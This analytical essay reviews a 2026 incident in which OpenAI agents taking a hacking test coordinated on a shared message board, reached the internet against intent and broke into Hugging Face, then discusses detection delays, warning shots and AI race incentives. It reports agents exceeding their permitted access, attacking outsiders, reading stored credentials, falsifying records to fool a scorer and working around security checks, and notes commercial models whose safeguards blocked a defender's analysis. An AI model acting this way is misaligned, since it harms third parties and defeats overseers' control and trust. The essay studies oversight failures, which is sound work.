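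## What did the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face show about detection and delay?

The break-in at Hugging Face left an unusually detailed record of how long people took to notice, interpret and stop AI agents doing something nobody had asked for. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with exact times for the main events, and outside investigators published their own findings the same day. Most of the four lags can now be measured in days or hours.

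### From the first message to the disclosure

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them use Artifactory, the package store where agents had begun leaving notes in May.

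OpenAI's technical report gives the dates below. Day 0 is the day of the first message.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | 0 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | 14 | Agents use the package store to reach the internet against OpenAI's intentions |
| Late May | About 14 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
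| June 27 | 46 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| July 4 and 5 | 53–54 | The agents' activity knocks out the store, and staff open a security incident |
| July 7 and 8 | 56–57 | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt store, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | 60 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | 62 | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends |
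| July 16 | 65 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | 68 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | 69 | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | 70 | OpenAI discloses its role |

No run was stopped until 68 days after the first message and 22 days after the June alert. The agents moved much faster. At Hugging Face, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work together).

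The starting point is slightly arbitrary. Agents had written a file to the store as early as April 20, and counting from that date would make the total 90 days. But one stray file is a very weak signal, whereas a message asking other agents for help is hard to explain innocently once somebody has read it.

### Which lag took longest?

The internal team noticed the agents' activity in late May, about two weeks after the first message. Interpreting it took four fifths of the total time. As far as the published record shows, nobody with the authority to stop the agents saw them as dangerous until July 19, about 54 days after the team's observation.

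Deciding how to respond and acting on the decision were quick by comparison. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, so the two steps took at most 5 hours and 34 minutes. Staff must have spent some of that time working out what the alert meant.

OpenAI had also acted quickly two weeks earlier, when it thought it had an ordinary security problem. On July 5, staff discovered that the package store had been taken over, and they took it offline the same day. They removed the shared login that agents had been using, blocked the weak points they knew about and told the store's developer. These fixes repaired the software but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for a way out. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC that night agents were back on the internet.

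Some of the 54 days might count as time lost in deciding, but interpretation seems the better explanation. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the incident that in early July the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". Still, the staff who let the evaluation run on June 27 knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the store to get further into the network. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. If they saw the danger and thought the test results were worth it, they made a bad decision about a signal they understood.

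No catastrophe was close, so the break-in had no real point of no return. But the first commands on Hugging Face's servers are a useful stand-in for one, because after July 11 OpenAI could no longer prevent the break-in.

| Signal | Time left before the break-in | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board | About 46 days | None that OpenAI has reported |
| June 27: monitoring alert | 14 days | Staff advise letting the evaluation continue |
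| July 5: investigation of the outage | 6 days | Staff rebuild the store, and evaluations resume two days later |
| July 19: new alert | None, 8 days too late | Staff begin stopping the evaluation within 5 hours and 34 minutes |

A response as fast as the last one would have fitted easily into any of the three earlier windows. All three therefore satisfied the inequality that defines a usable window, but OpenAI didn't use any of them.

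Even the fast response on July 19 was slow compared with the agents, which by then were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. After four hours, they controlled one of the underlying machines. Completing the response also took much longer than starting it. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the main model's family by July 23, but found another saved version still running and shut it down on July 29.

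### Why did nobody put the signals together?

One team saw the message board in late May, and the on-call staff learned about it on June 27. But the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 either did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests even though these leaders did not understand what some of their colleagues had already seen.

The behavior also didn't fit the company's categories. OpenAI concedes that agents can misbehave in ways that are neither standard safety incidents nor standard security incidents, and that recognizing this misbehavior can take several specialist teams. The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks other machines for ways in. During a test of hacking ability, a port sweep could easily look like the test working as intended, although OpenAI hasn't said that this misled its staff.

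OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it covered only many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, not these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes of a severe alert, so a day would be plenty of time. But the warning wouldn't have helped if staff had reacted as they did on June 27.

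According to Reuters reporting carried by the news site CTech, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company often ran several evaluations at once, each producing data so quickly that employees struggled to monitor them all in real time.

The harm from the delay went beyond lost time, because a fault that people miss during training can become a habit that the finished model brings to its next task. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools in ways the company hadn't intended, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the runs.

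### How the victim noticed

Hugging Face reacted faster, even though the agents weren't its own. It cut them off on July 13, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Its monitoring system used AI to separate suspicious events from ordinary activity, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

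Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Safeguards meant to prevent attacks can therefore make an attack harder to analyze, unless the victim already has a suitable model ready.

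Two days was still too long to contain agents that spread in less than 13 hours. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

At that point, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI knew by July 19 that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies could have worked out what had happened by sharing what they knew, but neither knew it had a reason to contact the other. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When the staff contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

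### The outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated for METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine researchers there in some depth. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and the records of about 1,300 agents, including their raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

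OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

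The investigation leaves an important gap in the evidence about delay. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to cover June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine the first messages in May, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how its staff responded. They can confirm a good deal about the agents, but the timeline of who knew what inside OpenAI rests mainly on the company's account.

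OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except in places they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that some of their judgment calls while drafting were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their conclusions.

Another limitation is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive, though it plainly was. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend more on the model's interpretation.

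### What did the agents want?

OpenAI initially said the agents were looking for solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

Many of the agents had tasks that probably couldn't be done. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out what the flags had to be without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they hoped private data at Hugging Face would help them fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, according to an AI classification that the investigators had no time to check closely.

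The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents falsified some of their own records to fool the scorer. They also frequently thought about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step, but they very rarely thought about hiding from people.

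The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others kept some limits even while breaking into servers. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative.

None of the agents told a human. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was going on. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Giving agents a simple channel for reporting problems would take little effort, and a single report on July 8 would have reached OpenAI three days before the break-in. But so few agents considered reporting that the channel might well have gone unused.

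### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 disclosure, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but the disclosure did not mention that a team had seen the message board in May, or that there had been an alert in June and an outage in early July. A reader could therefore have thought that OpenAI caught the problem at the first sign.

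Security Affairs' *Reuters* quotes Reuters's finding that at least a week passed between the model's first troubling behavior and when OpenAI realized the model was responsible. OpenAI staff had spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* adds that the companies first communicated on July 20, according to four people including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. OpenAI's technical report says the company had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Both accounts can be right if Wolf and the others meant the first conversation about who was responsible.

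Sixty-nine days passed between the first message and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, much longer than "at least a week" suggests. For most of that time, some of OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem.

The public learned this in stages. In late July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted how much the two companies had revealed. On August 6, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference, had described the message board and the July outage. The late-May observation and the June alert became public only with the technical report, 36 days after the first disclosure.

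Anyone who judged the incident in July from OpenAI's first account would have concluded that detection worked much better than it did. A company has good reasons to investigate before it publishes, and OpenAI eventually disclosed a lot that embarrassed it.

### Did the warning work?

The optimistic reading is that the system was strained but contained the incident. The agents were conspicuous, setting off an alert and crashing a service before they reached Hugging Face. The damage was limited. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. People stopped the agents, which don't seem to have fought back. When Hugging Face cut off the last of them on July 13, one mistook the error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

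OpenAI also thinks the behavior was largely avoidable. In preliminary tests after the incident, giving its models the instructions and software setup used in its commercial products reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100 in some cases.

One reason for pessimism is that these agents carried on for weeks while barely hiding from people. They wrote to each other in a shared store on OpenAI's own network. Another company noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems finally alerted it.

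Luck may also have helped. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. They stopped a little over nine hours after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, and well before Hugging Face cut off the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was, and nobody has shown that a person did it on purpose. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced hundreds more agents until Monday.

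The optimists are right that signals came early, while people could still act on them, but the pessimists have the better case about whether people would act in time. OpenAI took about 54 days to interpret what it had seen, roughly 100 times as long as the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI avoided worse consequences because the agents had no plan that depended on this delay.

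### What the incident can't show

These agents sought access to other computers only to get a better test score, so the incident provides little evidence of how an AI seeking power for its own purposes would behave. Such an AI would have a reason to avoid shared message boards, keep its activity low enough not to crash anything and avoid attacking outsiders. OpenAI took two weeks to notice the first messages, which is probably close to the best case for detection.

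The timeline also doesn't show how far away a real point of no return was, and it can't confirm Cotra's view that the incident went more than halfway to an AI takeover. The figures come from one company, which was running tests with its usual safeguards off. Another company might have stopped the agents in June or never received an alert.

On July 19, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the agents. This response time calls for the same caution, because no one has reported that the agents were trying to keep themselves running.

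## Why might people discount an early warning?

Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued. Governments and the public could make the same mistake on a larger scale. They might get used to alarming behavior, dismiss each failure as a bug, or draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. Competition might also keep them from acting on a warning they understood.

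### Getting used to bad news

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get used to alarming AI behavior because it will get worse in small steps. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were not alarmed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that slightly more determined attempts won't make the news, and that more skillful ones will seem like an old story.

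An early alarm that is wrong about one AI system can make people quicker to dismiss later alarms about better systems. This has been called the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

Suppose people react only when an incident is at least twice as bad as the one before, and each incident is 50 percent worse than the last. They will never react, even though the tenth incident is 38 times as bad as the first. If they compared each incident with the first instead, they would react to the third.

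Thresholds fixed in writing in advance are a sensible defense against habituation, but they work only if nobody keeps moving them. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between consecutive risk reports. A company can have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders need to be able to check that the company isn't just getting used to the danger.

The events of 2026 are partial evidence against the Lemoine effect. The break-in at Hugging Face caused much more alarm than the laboratory tests had, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI". People evidently still react when an incident is much worse than they are used to, or when it harms someone outside the laboratory. A better test would be how they respond to the next few break-ins of about the same size.

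### Bug or warning?

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people are drawing a conclusion when they call an event a warning shot. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch. A promise to worry once there has been a warning shot is therefore circular, because people will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

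Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that made threats against users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry them out, so people found the threats funny, set them to music and turned them into memes. Gwern compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. The child's threat is funny partly because the child is weak, but also because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults. Nobody can be as confident that AI will turn out well.

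People also draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Commanders came close to ordering nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the danger was exaggerated, since no attack followed. But the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the danger was small. If there had been ten near misses, each with a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war, there would still have been a 35 percent chance of avoiding war.

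Organizations make a similar mistake when they break a safety rule, see nothing go wrong and conclude that they didn't need the rule. Safety researchers call this the normalization of deviance. Gwern thinks it explains why investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions find so many earlier warnings that people ignored.

That evidence has a weakness, though, because investigators study the factories that exploded. Other factories may have had just as many small faults without exploding, and a factory that closed for every fault would never make anything. Staff who ignore a warning are sometimes right, which is easy to forget after an accident.

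Gwern rightly criticizes people who demand a warning shot but won't say what would count as one. The criticism is much weaker against someone who names an event in advance, such as an AI breaking into another company's servers without being told to, because people can check whether that happened, whatever they conclude from it.

### What would change people's minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of the AI risk debate to name such events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the 22 participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, debating and forecasting.

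The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all experts in relevant fields, referred by the effective altruism community or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Of the eleven skeptics, two were experts and nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

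A group skeptical of AI risk and a group worried about it estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate went from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's went from 25 percent to 20 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed.

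The participants also looked for events, most of them by 2030, that would change their estimates. The table shows four of these events and the median estimate each group said it would give if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% |
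| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.1% | 6% |

Of 33 candidate questions, the one about the evaluators' finding was the best at bringing skeptics and worried participants closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every worried participant. For the median pair, the answer was expected to shrink the gap between the two from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

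Even that small gain depends on the evaluators not finding the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. In that case, the worried participant would become a little less worried, and the gap between the two participants would shrink to about 19 points. If the evaluators did find the abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the worried participant would go from 22.9 to 30.5 percent while the skeptic would barely move, from 0.20 to 0.22 percent.

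A warning could move skeptics more than the small expected change in their estimates suggests, because that change is partly a result of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect evidence to raise that estimate very much. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance that they would soon put the risk at 1 percent, their estimate today should already be at least 0.2 percent. The expected change is small largely because skeptics thought the warnings were unlikely. The median skeptic gave the evaluators' finding a 1 percent chance, but would raise their risk estimate tenfold if it occurred.

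People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree on what to do. One skeptic called 1 percent a high risk. Another said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. If many skeptics share this view, a warning that raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent could matter a great deal, even if the worried group's estimate remained far higher.

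When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on a question about deadly AI disasters, their median estimate of existential risk rose to 37 percent if the disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, their median fell to 17 percent. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. One possible reason for the lower answers is that people who had survived two disasters might act to reduce the danger from AI. A skeptic similarly said that a limited warning could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm.

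For each group, the most informative event due by 2030 was a change of opinion among people it already trusted. The skeptics would hardly react if prominent alignment researchers became less worried, but would react strongly if superforecasters became more worried. Respected people inside each camp may therefore have to accept a warning before the rest do.

The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because they come from 22 people who made conditional forecasts three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. People are also bad at predicting their own reactions. The worried participants often didn't expect particular new policies to change their estimates much, but during the project three of them lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

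The best question was also vague about what counts as "evading shutdown". An AI could do it by renting a new server whenever someone switched off an old one, or by breaking into a guarded data center and hiding there. The second is much harder, so people who had agreed on the question might still argue about whether an AI had evaded shutdown.

### Could a disaster teach the wrong lesson?

People could take a disaster seriously and still respond in the wrong way, especially if it involves a weak AI and they learn nothing from it about stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands. The companies could then ask to move even faster, to build AI that could defend against the next pandemic.

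Anthropic has already made a version of this argument. In 2025, it partly disrupted a hacking campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent. It argued publicly that companies should keep developing such models because the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defense.

That answer served the company's interests, but it was also partly right. Hugging Face needed AI to analyze the July attack in hours instead of days, and defenders will generally need good AI if attackers have it. The answer works against people who misuse AI but much less well against a misaligned AI, because a more capable model is safer only if its aims are also better or people can control it. After a disaster, people will have to work out whether the problem is misuse or misalignment while companies with a lot of money at stake offer their own explanations.

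Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the response to COVID. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts were already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Researchers still debate whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

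The comparison with COVID is weak because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, whereas OpenAI confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face. It may also be too optimistic about AI, because stopping AI development would require a far greater sacrifice than banning the most dangerous virus research. Few scientists do that research, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible.

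### Eight tests for a warning

In August 2026, researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. They applied the first seven to several possible disasters, including a pandemic caused with AI's help and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure such as power or water. They left out the last because it depends more on preparation than on the event.

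| Criterion | AI-caused pandemic | AI attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: it will plausibly happen | Yes, because AI lets more people develop dangerous pathogens | Yes, because hackers attacked infrastructure even before they had AI agents |
| Timely: people can still prevent worse | Doubtful, because governments would be busy with the pandemic | Probably |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
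| Sudden: people experience a clear moment | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks may grow gradually |
| Unexpected: it changes what people believe | Yes | Doubtful, because experts have predicted it for years |
| Attributable: people blame AI | Very hard | Easier |
| Backlash: people turn against AI development | Weak, because AI would help to fight the disease | Weak, because AI would help with defense |
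| Response available: a good policy is ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

Even a pandemic caused by AI might be a poor warning about AI, mostly because its cause would be hard to establish. Scientists haven't settled where COVID came from, or even where the 1918 flu began. With an AI-caused pandemic, investigators would also have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the pathogen might look natural. An AI company's records could reveal what happened, but only if the company had kept them, recognized the relevant conversations and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts and models, or use a model that no company was monitoring.

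Past attacks on infrastructure show that the public reacts to disruption more than to technical skill. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers lined up for gas, prices rose and the White House became involved.

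People could more easily blame AI for a cyberattack than for a pandemic. For example, when attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of their code changes revealed that they were using AI. But people might still direct their anger elsewhere. If a hostile country used AI to black out a city during an international crisis, the public would probably blame that country and demand better AI for its own side.

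People would have chosen the target in both cases, so neither is a direct warning of misaligned AI. The July break-in is closer to one. It came while people could still act, and it left no doubt that AI was responsible. But it wasn't very visceral, because nobody lost power or fuel and the victim was a platform for AI developers. It was also less surprising to people who had followed earlier tests than to everyone else.

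A list of eight conditions can make a warning look less likely to succeed than it is. If a warning had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time. In practice, the conditions often go together, and a warning could succeed without meeting all of them. There may also be more than one warning. If there were five, each with an independent 17 percent chance of success, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one succeeded. That chance would be lower if each warning made people less responsive to the next.

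The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that people shouldn't wait for one. Their standard for an adequate response is demanding because they want restraints on AI development itself. They would consider it a failure if a cyberattack led only to better security, although someone who thought that was the right response would consider it a success.

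### Would competitors race anyway?

Leaders might believe a warning and still go ahead because they expect a rival to do so. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that a more frightening disaster would not slow such a race.

In Tan's model, two rivals are competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it pays a cost *C* and has a chance *q* of getting an aligned AI, which brings a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each rival *D*. In the simplest version, the follower gets none of the prize but suffers just as much from a disaster. The advantage of going first is the leader's expected payoff minus the follower's:

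> (*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *C*) − (−(1 − *q*)*D*) = *qV* − *C*

The size of a disaster does not change the advantage of leading, because both rivals would suffer the same loss. Suppose the leader spends 10 to deploy and has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, but if deployment fails, each rival loses 200. The leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so leading is better by 40. If each rival would lose 2,000 instead, the leader can expect to lose 960 and the follower 1,000, so leading is still better by 40.

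Both rivals would be better off if nobody deployed the AI, since neither would lose anything. Tan calls such situations the "suicide region", where deploying first is rational even though the leader expects a loss. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because more deployments then have an expected loss but the rivals are no less eager to go first.

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that someone will deploy the AI anyway. Tan discusses a 2025 model from the research organization RAND in which both rivals can choose to hold back. If the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first, mutual restraint can be stable. With the numbers above, if your rival is holding back, you get zero by doing the same and lose 60 by deploying. A worse disaster then makes restraint more attractive, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

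Which model fits better depends on whether each side can tell what the other is doing. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could backfire, because a rival that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. The same warning could therefore do more good early in the race than late.

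Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be. But it could also show that a disaster is more likely, and the chance of success, *q*, does not cancel out. In the example, if a warning convinced both rivals that they had only a 5 percent chance of building an aligned AI, the leader would expect to lose 195 and the follower 190, so neither would want to go first. The warning would have to be very convincing to have this effect, since going first is the better choice as long as the chance of success is above 10 percent.

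If each rival believes its own AI is safer, a warning could even speed up the race. Suppose you give yourself a 50 percent chance of success and your rival 40 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, your advantage from going first rises from 40 to 60. If the loss would be 2,000, it rises to 240, because you now have much more reason to stop a rival you consider less careful from deploying first. Tan points to AI company leaders who have justified joining the race in roughly this way.

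Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives. A regulator could require a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would bear that cost, so it wouldn't cancel out. Or the rivals could agree to share the prize. In the original example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would remove the advantage of going first.

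Tan concedes that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to bring about rules like these. The model therefore gives good reason not to rely on fear to restrain competitors, but much weaker reason to discount warnings that lead governments to act.

### When disasters changed the rules

Some disasters have brought new rules quickly. In the fall of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. The following June, a new federal law required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger drug law since 1933.

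The elixir disaster meets the eight criteria well. The deaths were sudden and shocking, investigators could trace them to one company's product, and lawmakers already had a bill to work with. The United States also had little reason to fear that testing medicines would make it lose a race with a rival country. A similar AI incident would probably be harder to trace, and companies would warn that strict rules might help China.

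Air safety is another encouraging example. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, exhaustive investigations of every crash have helped the US Federal Aviation Administration keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn this way, because nobody can trace an AI's behavior to a faulty part. They noted that in August 2025 chatbots were still telling users what they wanted to hear, months after highly publicized cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

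A rule can work before anyone fully understands the fault. The 1938 drug law required evidence that a drug was safe, but not a complete theory of how it affected the body. Rules requiring hacking tests to be run in isolation could work the same way, though they would help much less against an AI that could get around the isolation or behave well until the tests ended.

The catastrophe in Tan's model is shared, but a small disaster can hurt one company more than its competitors. An airline whose plane crashes can lose customers and face lawsuits while its competitors carry on, and an AI company that caused a limited accident could suffer in the same way. The harm cancels out least between competitors in the early, survivable accidents that might serve as warnings, so companies have more reason to respond to them than the model suggests.

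How a government responds to a disaster may depend more on what officials were already prepared to do than on how closely the response fits the event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as their opportunity. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were ready to push for one.

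The example is uncomfortable because it also shows how a prepared group can steer a frightened country toward the wrong target. After a disaster, supporters of AI restrictions will have a plan, but so will companies, which will be ready to argue for more AI in defense. It would be safer to agree beforehand on which findings should trigger which actions, while people can still examine the reasoning calmly. A government that had done this and drafted the necessary orders would also have less to decide once the warning came.

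## What did companies and governments do after the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure gave companies and governments a public warning, and their response is a test of whether people act on one. By December 4, 136 days later, the two companies with the most serious incidents had stopped or delayed some of their own work, but neither the US government nor the EU had required them to.

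### What did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI had shut down almost all work with the main model's family by day 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On day 20, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* that OpenAI had slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. On day 28, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the slowdown, the break-in and Astra's abilities. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, not just before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" level.

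Some of the work stopped for longer than the two weeks that many accounts mention. On day 28, OpenAI said that it had paused Astra's training for more than two weeks, that much of the work on Astra had still not resumed, and that its largest training run was on hold until new safety rules were ready. Altman attributed the slowdown to a series of research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment while abilities were growing faster than expected, and said no single event was behind it. The break-in therefore explains only part of the slowdown, since OpenAI's rules on hacking might have delayed Astra anyway.

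The delay was short. In September, within about six weeks of OpenAI's statement, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. By November, the public could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What does OpenAI monitor now?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company hadn't used its monitoring software on the hacking tests because it had underestimated the model. In August, OpenAI began extending this monitoring to evaluations and reinforcement learning, the stages when models get internet access and control of other software. The monitoring uses other AI models to check an agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to get around safety measures. In October, the company wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*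 that it monitored every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The monitoring is a real change, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something cheaper. It adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

If staff don't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, the system now pauses the activity automatically (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Work no longer continues past that limit while staff decide, but the pause doesn't help if they resolve the alert wrongly, as they did on June 27.

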